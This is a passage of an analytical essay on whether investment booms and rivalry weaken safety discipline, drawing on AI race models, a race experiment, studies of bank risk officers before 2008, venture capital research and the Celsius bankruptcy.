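These percentages follow from invented capabilities and payoffs, so they are not forecasts, but the direction of the effects is informative. In this model, the risk rises when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know who is ahead. The last result counts against the hope that transparency will calm a race.

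In this model, a boom could raise the risk by funding more teams, or by making first place much more valuable than second, which works like higher enmity. It could also reduce the risk if computing power came to decide the race, because *μ* would rise and teams would gain little by skimping on safety.

However, the size of the prize has no effect on its own. A disaster destroys the whole value of success, so doubling that value also doubles what a careless team stands to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out a related assumption, that a disaster harms all firms equally. A larger prize lowers standards only if the loss from an accident grows less than proportionally.

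### Doubling the prize

A game with two firms shows this. They compete for a prize *V*, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, they split the prize. Otherwise, the fast firm wins 80% of the time. A fast firm also bears an expected accident cost *D*. Each cell below gives the expected payoff of the firm on the left.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
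| **Careful** | 0.5*V* | 0.2*V* |
| **Fast** | 0.8*V* − *D* | 0.5*V* − *D* |

Whatever its rival does, a firm that hurries gains 0.3*V* and loses *D*. If *D* is less than 0.3*V*, both firms hurry and each ends up with 0.5*V* − *D*, which is less than each would have had if both had been careful.

Suppose the prize is $10 billion and the accident cost is $4 billion. Moving faster would gain a firm $3 billion, less than the accident cost, so both firms stay careful and expect $5 billion each. Then a boom doubles the prize to $20 billion. Moving faster would now gain a firm $6 billion, more than the accident cost, so both firms switch to speed. Only an accident cost above $6 billion would keep them careful, up from $3 billion before the boom.

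After the switch, each firm expects $6 billion, which is less than the $10 billion it would get if both had stayed careful but more than the $5 billion it expected before the boom. Neither firm has become reckless or misjudged the risk, and both have reason to be pleased with the boom, even though expected accident costs have risen from zero to $8 billion.

The result depends on how much speed helps. If a fast firm beat a careful one only 60% of the time, speed would add 0.1*V* to its expected winnings, and a $4 billion accident cost would keep both firms careful until the prize reached $40 billion.

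It also depends on *D* staying fixed while *V* grows. A company worth more has more to lose, and if the expected cost of hurrying were 40% of the prize, both firms would stay careful however large the prize became. This objection is serious for accidents that would ruin the developer, but much weaker for accidents that mostly hurt other people, because a higher share price does not make their injuries more expensive to the company. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns. The table above would be the same if a fast release imposed $50 billion of expected harm on outsiders who could never recover it.

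The threat of a catastrophe can also deter firms less when it would hurt their rivals too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe would hit every player, and finds that they race however large the catastrophe is. Intuitively, being careful protects a firm less if it expects to suffer from a rival's accident anyway.

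### When competition makes firms more careful

The opposite case starts from ordinary accidents that annoy customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI developer that sells access to its model to several competing companies. In his example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancellation, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training.

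The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. The agencies then bargain with it over fees, decide how much to spend themselves, and compete for customers. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can win business from its rivals. Because part of its gain comes out of their profits, it gains more than the industry does. With five agencies and moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), an agency gains about 2.3 times as much from a given safety improvement as the industry does. Competition therefore makes the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they maximized their joint profit.

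A larger prize also helps in this model. A bigger market means more chatbot conversations and more accidents to pay for, so the agencies have a stronger reason to prevent them. As the market grows, the agencies and the developer never spend less on safety and often spend more. This reverses the result of the two-firm game because the cost of accidents grows with sales.

The developer spends more on safety when it has more customers, because one improvement to the model helps all of them. But it may still spend less than would be best for the industry, because it has to bargain over fees and keeps only part of the value it creates. Fiercer competition among the agencies can make this worse by shrinking the profits that pay for safety. When the developer charges by usage, its safety spending tends to fall as the agencies' services become more alike.

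In this model, competition among customers makes them more careful but does not reliably make the developer more careful. Competition between developers appears only in an extension, where Tsoy argues that several developers would charge lower fees but spend the same on safety. That extension does not include a race to release first. He also considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks.

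Within those limits the argument is convincing, and it probably describes much of what AI companies call safety. A bank will not buy a chatbot that insults its clients, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to misuse against somebody else or less likely to escape the developer's control.

### People playing the race

Experiments can test whether people behave as the race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. A game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The company that got furthest won 100 units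 of play money, and tied companies split the prize.

A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings. The risk was proportional to the share of their choices that were unsafe. For a player who always chose unsafe development, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices.

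The arithmetic of the game may help explain the first result. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback. The player's expected prize is then about 90 units, compared with 50 from a tie, so taking some risk substantially increases the expected prize in every group.

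Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. When the companies were level and a player had just played safe, the odds of that player switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice. Some developers' safety frameworks allow for a similar response to what competitors do.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had played safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices from the analysis (*p* = 0.113). They also caution that these patterns do not establish cause and effect. Every player had one rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment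 cannot show how changing the number of rivals or the size of the prize would affect safety. Unsafe choices also could not hurt anyone outside the game.

There is even less direct evidence about AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. This warning identifies an incentive to test less but does not measure how often developers act on it. The report adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited.

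*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% on average. With practical countermeasures, the figure fell below 10%. These estimates are informed judgments, and nobody has yet measured the effect of competition on safety standards at AI developers.

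### Rivalry without a boom

A race and an investment boom can each happen without the other. Two governments could race to build a dangerous technology on fixed budgets, with no investors involved, and all the money in a boom could go to one company. AI developers have had both at once, so it is easy to mistake the effects of rivalry for effects of the money.

The two-firm game can separate them. Without a rival, a firm collects the prize whether or not it hurries. We assume that being careful still costs it 2% of the prize in postponed income. The table shows how high the expected accident cost must be to keep a firm careful.

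| | Prize of $10 billion | Prize of $20 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One firm | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Two rivals | $3 billion | $6 billion |

Here, adding a rival raises the necessary accident cost fifteenfold, while doubling the prize only doubles it. The exact ratio depends on the assumed 2% and 80%, but the two effects multiply in any version of the game, because rivalry determines what share of the prize depends on speed and money determines the size of the prize. The same boom therefore raises the necessary accident cost by $0.2 billion for a lone firm and by $3 billion for a firm with a rival.

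Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, make a similar comparison in a more realistic setting. Firms keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop, and the further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends everyone's profits. A lone firm stops when the percentage gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. Two rivals who can see each other's decisions go at least as far as the lone firm would, but they eventually stop. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until a disaster happens.

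The stopping rule uses percentage gains, so doubling profits at every stage would not change when anyone stops. As in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a disaster wipes out the entire prize, so a larger prize also means a larger loss. More money would make the firms stop later only if it increased the relative reward for being ahead.

The models disagree about rivalry and money largely because they cover different harms:

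| Model | Harm | Who bears it | Effect of more rivalry | Effect of a larger prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | A disaster caused by the winning AI | All teams equally | Usually less safety | None by itself |
| The two-firm game | An accident caused by haste | The fast firm | Less safety | Less safety, if the accident cost stays fixed |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A disaster during development | Both firms | As much risk as a lone firm takes, or more | None, if all profits grow in proportion |
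| Tsoy | Everyday errors in use | Companies that buy access | More care by those companies than their joint profit justifies, mixed effects on the developer | The same safety or more |

In all of these models, a firm deciding how careful to be considers harm to outsiders only if that harm would lead to a fine or a lost sale. Yet the prize is most likely to grow faster than the cost of an accident when the harm falls on outsiders.

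The mortgage data are the only real measurement of the boom and competition side by side. Subprime lenders refused fewer people where they had more competitors, even after the economists allowed for growth in applications. They also refused fewer where applications grew faster, even after the economists allowed for the number of competitors. But the boom helped bring in those competitors, so some of the effect of competition came indirectly from money. The same is probably true of AI, where developing a frontier model takes billions of dollars and few rivals could keep competing without investors.

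The timing of cuts to safety testing could help show whether rivalry or money is the main force at AI developers. If it is rivalry, developers would shorten their tests after a competitor's release, even when their own funding has not changed. If it is money, they would shorten them as their valuations rise, even when they are well ahead of competitors.

Halving the prize in the two-firm game would halve the gain from speed, but firms that would lose little enough from an accident would still hurry. An enforceable rule that made both firms careful would remove that gain, whatever the size of the prize. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause or slowdown if every competitor joined. Amodei, Anthropic's head, added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

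## How risk officers fared in banks before 2008

The race models treat a firm as one decision-maker who weighs speed against accidents. In a real bank, some employees earn the revenue and others try to stop them from taking too much risk. The second group belongs to the risk function, the staff and board committee responsible for measuring and limiting the bank's risks. If booms weaken safety discipline, its members should be among the first to lose influence. Banks before 2008 are a good place to check this, because listed US companies must disclose their executive officers and the pay of the top five.

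### Scoring the risk functions of 72 banks

The most thorough study is by Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They started with the 100 largest US bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) and kept the 72 with listed shares, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From annual reports and other filings, they collected six facts about each company for every year from 1994 to 2009:

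- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole firm
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay, not counting shares and options, compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
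- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

They combined the six measures into a weighted sum, the Risk Management Index, using a standard statistical method to choose weights that capture as much of the variation among banks as possible. In 2005 and 2006 the scores ranged from 0.14 at Corus Bankshares, a Chicago property lender that failed in 2009, to 1.27 at Wells Fargo. Citigroup, the largest bank in the sample, scored only 0.48.

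The six facts cover risk officers' rank, pay, expertise and meetings, but not whether a risk officer ever stopped a deal. Ellul and Yerramilli took seriously the possibility that banks appoint risk managers merely to satisfy regulators while the trading desks keep the real power. They cite David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to warn his superiors about subprime loans but could not restrain them.

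The main outcome was tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses. The measure was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which is about twelve days. Across the whole sample, that average was 4.7%.

### Banks with stronger risk functions lost less

Ellul and Yerramilli first compared the banks' scores from before the crisis with their results in 2007 and 2008, controlling for size, capital, profitability and the mix of loans and deposits. They then followed the same banks from 1995 to 2010. The table shows the differences associated with a score one standard deviation higher (0.28 points, slightly less than the gap between Citigroup and Bank of America). The percentage-point figures are calculated from their estimates.

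| Period and measure | Difference at a bank with the higher score |
| --- | --- |
| 2007–08: average fall on the worst days | About 0.8 percentage points smaller, or 10.6% |
| 2007–08: bad loans | Lower by about 0.5% of assets |
| 2007–08: profit | Higher by about 0.5% of assets, which nearly doubles the average |
| 2007–08: annual share return | About 9 percentage points higher |
| 1995–2010: tail risk, comparing different banks | 5.4% lower |
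| 1995–2010: tail risk, comparing each bank with itself over time | 13.2% lower |

These differences were large in the crisis years, but Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying them to ordinary times. A good score on the index also didn't guarantee safety. Wachovia scored above average and still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

It is less clear how the stronger risk functions helped. In a first comparison, banks that had them held fewer risky mortgage securities. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very largest banks holding a disproportionate share of these securities.

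Banks with higher scores for their risk functions had significantly better share returns only during the crisis. A chief executive who watched the share price in 2005 would have seen no reason to give the risk officer more power, even though the benefit was only two or three years away.

### Good controls or cautious banks

A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. The officer would then be a sign of the bank's caution, not the cause of its lower losses. Ellul and Yerramilli tried three ways to tell the two explanations apart.

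The simplest approach was to compare each bank with itself over time. If a bank's culture never changes, it cannot explain why the bank's tail risk is lower in the years after its score rises. This comparison produced the 13.2% figure, but it rests on limited evidence because the scores hardly change. A bank's identity, its changing finances and the calendar year together account for 95% of the variation in the index, while finances and year alone account for 40%.

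The 13.2% also depends on how Ellul and Yerramilli built the index. They recalculated the weights every year, so a bank's score can change even when its risk function hasn't. In their internet appendix (2012), they repeated the test with weights fixed for the whole period. The estimated effect fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. The results for the crisis years and the comparisons between banks held up, so they deserve more confidence.

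Many banks strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. In their second approach, Ellul and Yerramilli calculated how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs and used that figure to predict each bank's own later score, because other banks' choices should not reflect that bank's temperament. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk, but only at the 10% significance level, short of the usual 5%. The method also fails if banks of similar size changed in some other way at the same time.

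The third approach allowed for the possibility that past losses drive both current risk and current controls. It estimated an effect more than four times as large as the comparison of each bank with itself did, which is hard to believe. The standard check on this method returned a *p*-value of 1.000, which often means the check had no power to detect a problem.

The study makes a good case that banks with strong risk functions fared better, and a moderate case that the risk functions were part of the reason. Benjamin Keys and his co-authors found something similar at mortgage lenders. Fewer of a lender's mortgages defaulted when its risk manager received a larger share of the total pay for top executives.

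### Nine years after the Russian crisis

In August 1998, Russia defaulted on part of its debt and bank shares plunged around the world. Banks that lost heavily had reason to reexamine their controls. If they learned from the losses, their risk functions should have improved more than other banks' did.

Ellul and Yerramilli found no sign of this. From 1999 to 2009, banks whose tail risk in 1998 had been above the median scored 0.075 lower on the index than other banks with similar size and finances, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their scores also rose no faster than other banks' in the two years after the crisis, from 2000 to 2003, or from 2003 to 2006. These tests covered only 37 to 55 banks, so they could have missed a modest improvement, but all three estimates showed a slight decline relative to other banks.

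Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz found the same persistence in losses. The financial institutions that did worst in 1998 were also among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008, although trouble in Russia caused the first crisis and American housing caused the second.

This does not fit well with Minsky's or Berger and Udell's accounts of fading caution, because these banks do not seem to have become more careful in the first place. It also weakens the case that the housing boom eroded discipline, because a bank whose risk function was already weak in 1999 and still weak in 2006 did not lose its discipline during the boom.

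### More chief risk officers, with less standing

In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008, all of them did. The average index score rose as well, from 0.48 in 1994 to 0.68 in 2003, and then slipped to 0.64 in 2007. Because of the changing weights, the 2003 and 2007 scores come from slightly different yardsticks, so it is safer to follow the components one by one. (The frequency of meetings is no help here, since Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with that year's average.)

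| | 1994 | 1998 | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 | 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank has a chief risk officer | 40% | 59% | 91% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Risk officer is an executive officer | 29% | 31% | 55% | 63% | 49% | 52% |
| Risk officer is among the five highest paid | 11% | 23% | 32% | 30% | 28% | 34% |
| Risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's | 20% | 20% | 35% | 28% | 26% | 28% |
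| Risk committee has an experienced independent director | 31% | 51% | 39% | 49% | 54% | 55% |

Every component improved gradually over the period as a whole, as Ellul and Yerramilli say, but some declined during the boom years. Between 2003 and 2007, the last few banks without a chief risk officer appointed one and more boards gained an experienced director, but the officers themselves lost standing. Their pay fell from 35% of the chief executive's to 26%. The share with executive rank rose until 2005, then dropped by 15 percentage points in two years. After the crisis, it recovered to almost 65% in 2009.

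This is the pattern one would expect if banks added formal controls during the boom but were less constrained by them, but the evidence is thin. The fall in executive rank amounts to only about ten of the roughly 70 banks in the sample. The pay figures are partly guesswork, because a bank need not disclose its risk officer's pay unless the officer is among its five highest-paid executives. Where pay was undisclosed, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed it was just below that of the fifth-highest-paid executive, which is probably too high. A rise in chief executives' pay would also lower the ratio, even if no bank had demoted its risk officer.

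### What supervisors saw at eleven large firms

Rank and pay are indirect evidence of risk officers' influence. In November 2007, bank supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the US asked about it directly. They sent a long questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms, interviewed senior managers, and compared the firms that had lost heavily by the end of the year with those that had not. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) reports the results without naming the firms.

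Most of the losses came from collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank made a CDO by pooling mortgage securities and dividing the income from them into slices. The owners of the "super-senior" slice were paid first, so rating agencies gave it their top grade and banks treated it as almost riskless. Some banks kept huge amounts of it.

| | Firms with larger losses | Firms that did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
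| Growth | Expanded faster than their controls could handle, or fought to defend a leading market position | Some stayed out of risky businesses because the possible returns did not justify the risk |
| Limits | Sometimes let business units exceed them freely | Kept to them more strictly as markets changed |
| Warnings | Reached top managers in 2007, when it was becoming too late to act | Reached top managers at some firms by mid-2006 |
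| Valuation | Relied on credit ratings and priced super-senior slices near full value | Did their own analysis, and sometimes sold a few assets to see what price they would fetch |
| Communication | Left business units to decide in isolation | Used default data from their consumer lending to judge the risk of CDOs |

Firms that spotted the problem in mid-2006 had up to a year to sell or insure their holdings while it was still cheap to do so. Some others kept adding to theirs until the summer of 2007, despite a range of data showing stress among subprime borrowers.

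Some of the firms with heavy losses failed to see the risk, while others saw it and accepted it. Among those that missed it, a common error was to assume that a super-senior CDO would be as stable as a corporate bond with the same rating, although CDOs had no long price history. Better measurement would have helped only these firms. The others needed someone who could overrule managers who knowingly took the risk.

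Banks split in a similar way over loans for company buyouts. Investors were so eager to buy these loans that borrowers could demand weaker protections for the lender. Some banks ignored their own limits to stay in the market. Others saw the protections disappearing and cut how much they were willing to lend. Competitive pressure therefore did not force every bank to lower its standards, even at the height of the boom.

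At the firms the supervisors visited that did better, risk managers were independent, had authority, and dealt constantly with the people running the business. Risk managers at the firms that struggled had less contact with the business, but the supervisors did not find that they lacked independence. An organization chart would probably have shown little difference between the two groups.

These findings have several weaknesses. The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money, so hindsight could have made those firms' habits look worse and other firms' habits look wiser. They relied heavily on what managers told them. They also finished before the worst of the crisis, and Bear Stearns nearly collapsed the month they published.

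A year later, the supervisors asked twenty large firms to rate their own practices against the recommendations made since the crisis began. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) describes the ratings as too favorable overall and the remaining work as substantial. The supervisors also wrote, more bluntly than before, that the influence of revenue producers "clearly exceeded" that of risk managers. Nearly all the firms had since given their risk functions more authority and resources.

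### Lehman, HBOS and Goldman Sachs

Official inquiries into individual banks documented that imbalance. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, published his findings on the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2010. In 2006, Lehman had begun to invest much more of its own money in commercial property, company takeovers and risky corporate loans. Its overall risk limit, roughly a cap on what it was prepared to lose in a year, was $2.3 billion for 2006. Lehman raised the limit to $3.3 billion for 2007 and $4 billion for 2008. When its exposure passed the limit in the second half of 2007, it kept most of its investments and raised the limit. Its stress tests, which estimated losses in a crisis, left out many of its property and private equity investments.

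Lehman's respected chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, objected to some of the deals. In 2007, management moved her to a job in government relations and gave her post to the former chief financial officer. Valukas did not find that Lehman's executives had broken the law by taking these risks, since courts give managers wide freedom to make bad business decisions. Lehman had set the risk limit itself and was entitled to change it.

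Lehman raised its risk limit just as keeping it became expensive, which is clear evidence that the bank's risk discipline eroded. Its formal controls, including the limit, the stress tests and the chief risk officer, were all still in place when it failed.

The case of HBOS, a large British bank that needed a rescue in 2008, is more ambiguous. Paul Moore was its head of group regulatory risk from 2002 to 2004. In evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, he said he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. He believed that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him for the warning. A sales manager took over his responsibilities. HBOS and Crosby denied the accusation. HBOS had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and KPMG did not support Moore's account, but it was also the bank's auditor and so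 had an interest in the outcome.

Moore dealt mainly with how HBOS sold products to ordinary customers, whereas the biggest losses came from lending to companies, so keeping him might not have saved the bank. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' broader finding in 2013 is more useful than the dispute about his dismissal. It concluded that the central risk function had low status compared with the business divisions because HBOS had chosen to let the divisions largely control their own risks. The corporate division went on to lose about £25 billion, a fifth of its loans. The central risk function may therefore have had little power for the boom to erode.

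Goldman Sachs shows that a bank at the center of the mortgage business could still change course. In December 2006, its mortgage traders lost money for about ten days in a row. The losses were small, but the chief financial officer, David Viniar, called traders and risk managers to a meeting, and they decided to cut the firm's exposure more than half a year before the market seized up. According to the US Senate subcommittee that investigated the episode, Goldman later bet against mortgages and made a good deal of money doing so in 2007.

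Goldman's risk function protected the bank, as it was meant to, but the bank went on selling mortgage securities to clients. In 2010, Goldman paid $550 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about one of them.

### Whether bankers' pay was to blame

A popular explanation for all this is pay. If a bank gives its executives bonuses for this year's profits, but the losses from risky loans appear years later and fall on shareholders, the executives have a strong incentive to ignore the risk officer. If this explanation is right, banks whose chief executives owned more shares, and so stood to lose along with other shareholders, should have done better in the crisis.

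Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, found that banks whose chief executives had incentives better aligned with shareholders' interests did no better in the crisis, with some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options, or a larger part of their pay in cash bonuses, did not do worse. The chief executives did not sell their shares before or during the crisis and lost enormous sums, which suggests that they did not know a crash was coming.

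Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009) found that between 2000 and 2008, the top executive teams received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman from bonuses and share sales. They used these figures to dispute the common belief that the crisis had wiped out the executives' wealth. An executive can lose a fortune on paper and still be far richer than if the bank had been run cautiously. They concluded that the influence of incentives on risk-taking should be "taken seriously" (quoted in Bhagat and Bolton, 2011).

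This is a fair objection to treating the executives' losses as proof that they had good incentives. But cashing out early does not explain why chief executives with more to lose did not run safer banks than those with less.

Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, studied the amount of executive pay instead of its form. Their 2010 draft reported that financial firms with higher executive pay for their size also had more volatile shares and more exposure to subprime mortgages. They argue that this is mostly because risky firms have to pay more, rather than because high pay encourages risk-taking, as the popular explanation holds. Executives receive much of their pay in shares, and shares in a risky firm are less attractive to own, so the firm has to pay more to recruit people. To check this, they used measures of each firm's risk from many years earlier and found that firms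 that had been risky in those earlier years paid more later.

In the draft, pay and risk were unrelated to the quality of the firms' governance, but both were higher where institutional investors owned more of the shares. This suggests that executives were giving some shareholders the risk they wanted. Ellul and Yerramilli's data fit that reading, since tail risk was higher at banks with more institutional owners and had no detectable relationship with how much the chief executive stood to gain from a rising or volatile share price.

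Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results can be reconciled with those of Cheng and his co-authors. Highly paid executives did run riskier firms, but poor alignment with shareholders does not seem to be the reason. Both results fit Baron and Xiong's finding that bank shareholders underestimate the danger in a lending boom, so aligning a chief executive's interests more closely with theirs may increase a bank's risk.

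None of these studies measured the pay of traders and loan officers, who took many of the risks. The Senior Supervisors Group reported in 2009 that firms admitted to rewarding revenue with little regard for risk, largely because they were competing to attract and keep talented staff. Such pay may well have weakened risk officers by giving a trader's colleagues more to gain from a profitable deal than from a risk officer's objection.

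### Whether the boom eroded anything

The banks had more risk officers, committees and experienced directors in 2007 than in 1994, so their formal controls had not eroded.

Risk controls did become less binding at some banks. Lehman's risk limit is the best-documented example, and the supervisors found several firms that ignored limits to keep growing. The decline in risk officers' rank and relative pay after 2003 is weaker evidence of the same change. At other banks, controls had probably never been binding. HBOS designed its risk function to be weak, and the banks that suffered in 1998 had weaker-than-average risk functions throughout the following decade.

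Risk control can also fail without any erosion of discipline. A risk officer who could veto a few bad deals a month in 2002 might have had the same authority in 2006, when the bank was doing five times as many deals, in securities that had never been through a downturn. The supervisors' description of firms that outgrew their controls fits this kind of failure better than it fits a decline in discipline. Similarly, an AI developer's safety team could keep its staff, rules and veto through a boom and still become inadequate because the models and the number of releases grew faster than the team's ability to check them.

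The differences between banks are the strongest evidence that a boom doesn't inevitably erode risk discipline. All 72 banks went through the same boom, with the same interest rates and many of the same competitors, but their risk functions differed enormously. A bank's characteristics before the boom seem to have mattered at least as much as the boom itself.

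## How crypto firms grew without working controls

Lehman Brothers was more than 150 years old when it raised its risk limit, but a company founded during a boom may never set one. Startups often build controls because an outsider insists on them. For example, an investor wants reliable accounts before paying, or a regulator wants a written risk policy. When investors compete for a stake, a founder can take money from whoever asks for the fewest controls, and the company may grow very large before anyone makes it build them.

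In the last months before a collapse, a company that never had working controls can look just like one whose controls eroded. Only erosion shows that a company became less disciplined, because its controls once stopped profitable decisions. A boom may still be to blame for missing controls, since in quieter years the same company might have had to build them to raise money.

### What venture investors do when money is plentiful

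Gompers and Lerner (2000) found in *Money chasing deals?* that venture capital funds pay more for stakes in young companies when more money flows into the funds. Because better startups could both attract more money and justify higher prices, Gompers and Lerner looked for inflows unrelated to startup quality. They used the money flowing into buyout funds, which buy established companies, because pension funds and university endowments tend to put money into both kinds of fund at once. The venture capital inflows they isolated this way also raised prices.

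Higher prices can weaken an investor's position because the same money buys a smaller share of the company. For example, $10 million buys a quarter of a company worth $40 million but only an eighth of one worth $80 million. Gompers and Lerner measured prices but not how closely investors supervised the companies.

Abundant money also changes which companies get funded. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American startups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2004. They measured market activity by the number of other startups that got their first funding in the same quarter. By the end of 2010, 27% of the startups had gone bankrupt. The chance of bankruptcy was about 20% for startups first funded in a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile of activity) and 35% for those first funded in a busy one (the 75th).

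Startups funded in busy quarters also had bigger successes. Those that went public were worth about $54 million more than similar startups funded in quiet quarters. The median value of all startups that went public was $151 million. Startups from busy quarters also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors were backing riskier companies in hot markets, not simply worse ones. The same investors changed their behavior between quiet and busy quarters, so the arrival of new, inexperienced investors cannot explain the whole pattern. The pattern grew stronger when the economists used earlier fundraising by buyout funds to isolate the effect of money.

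None of this measures controls, since a startup with perfect accounts can still go bankrupt if nobody wants its product. But venture capital's payoffs give investors little reason to demand controls that slow a company down. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a startup that has a 5% chance of returning $1 billion and otherwise returns nothing. If stricter controls slowed its growth and cut that chance to 4.5%, they would cost the investor $5 million on average. Even if they saved half the investment whenever the startup failed, they would recover only about $4.8 million on average. These odds are invented, but returns this large do occur. Sequoia Capital made about 320 times its money on Google. The investor's calculation also leaves out customers' losses.

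The closest research on investor monitoring is *Cost of experimentation and the evolution of venture capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018). It describes a "spray and pray" approach in which investors give many startups a little money and limited governance, and are more willing to abandon them. However, it examines the effect of technology that made companies cheaper to start, not the effect of abundant capital. An earlier draft, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (2013), found the pattern strongest in industries where the cost of starting a company had fallen in this way. Investors clearly supervise less when it suits their strategy, but this research is weak evidence that booms cause them to.

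A boom may also make it harder to keep the people who run the controls. *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (Bai, 2025) found that startups hire more people when local venture capital becomes plentiful, but that those jobs end sooner. If risk staff leave as quickly as everyone else, a young company will have trouble building the institutional memory that Berger and Udell thought banks lose.

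### Celsius and the race for deposits

Celsius worked much like a bank. Customers deposited bitcoin and other crypto assets, and Celsius paid them interest, which it called rewards. It lent out or invested the deposits, hoping to earn more than it paid. In June 2020 it had about $680 million in assets, and by October 2021 press reports put the figure at $25 billion. Celsius froze withdrawals on June 12, 2022 and filed for bankruptcy a month later. The court appointed an examiner, Shoba Pillay, whose team interviewed 34 people and received about 231,000 documents from the company. The *Final Report of Shoba Pillay, Examiner* (2023) is the most detailed account of how a crypto lender's standards slipped.

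Celsius set its reward rates to beat its competitors, and told regulators that those rates were not correlated with what it earned. Its average rate rose from just under 5% in February 2020 to 7.5% in July. In one week of March 2021, it owed customers $1.74 in rewards for every dollar of revenue. From 2018 to June 2022, rewards exceeded the net revenue from customers' deposits by $1.36 billion.

Attracting more deposits made the problem worse, because Celsius could not find enough profitable uses for them. In July 2021, about a sixth of its assets earned nothing, even excluding its own crypto token, CEL. A company that pays 7.5% and leaves a sixth of its assets idle has to earn 9% on the rest to cover its rewards.

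Celsius therefore took more risk. It had started by lending to institutions that pledged enough collateral to cover their loans, but later it lent more and more without collateral.

| | Assets | Formal controls | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2020 | $680 million | One person working on credit risk, no written policy | Mostly loans to institutions and customers |
| December 2020 | $3.3 billion, by its own count | First meeting of a risk committee | About 14% of institutional loans wholly unsecured, and several borrowers over their credit limits |
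| Summer 2021 | $20 billion by August | A new risk team and draft policies on credit and market risk | A third or more of institutional loans unsecured |
| October 2021 | $25 billion | An approved risk framework | FTX's own token makes up 27% of collateral |
| May 2022 | Falling as customers withdraw | Policies on credit, market, liquidity and operational risk | 48% of institutional loans unsecured |

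Celsius kept adding formal controls while its lending became riskier. Some of the collateral gave it almost no protection. Alameda Research, a trading firm tied to the crypto exchange FTX, backed its loans with FTX's token. A presentation to the risk committee in October 2021 warned that the token would lose value just when Alameda was in trouble. By April 2022, that token and another closely tied to FTX made up more than half of the collateral Celsius held.

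According to Pillay, Celsius lost more than $800 million in 2021, primarily on four investments:

- Celsius borrowed $129 million from a firm called Equities First and pledged bitcoin and ether as security. When it tried to repay, Equities First could not return the collateral on time. Celsius lost $288 million.
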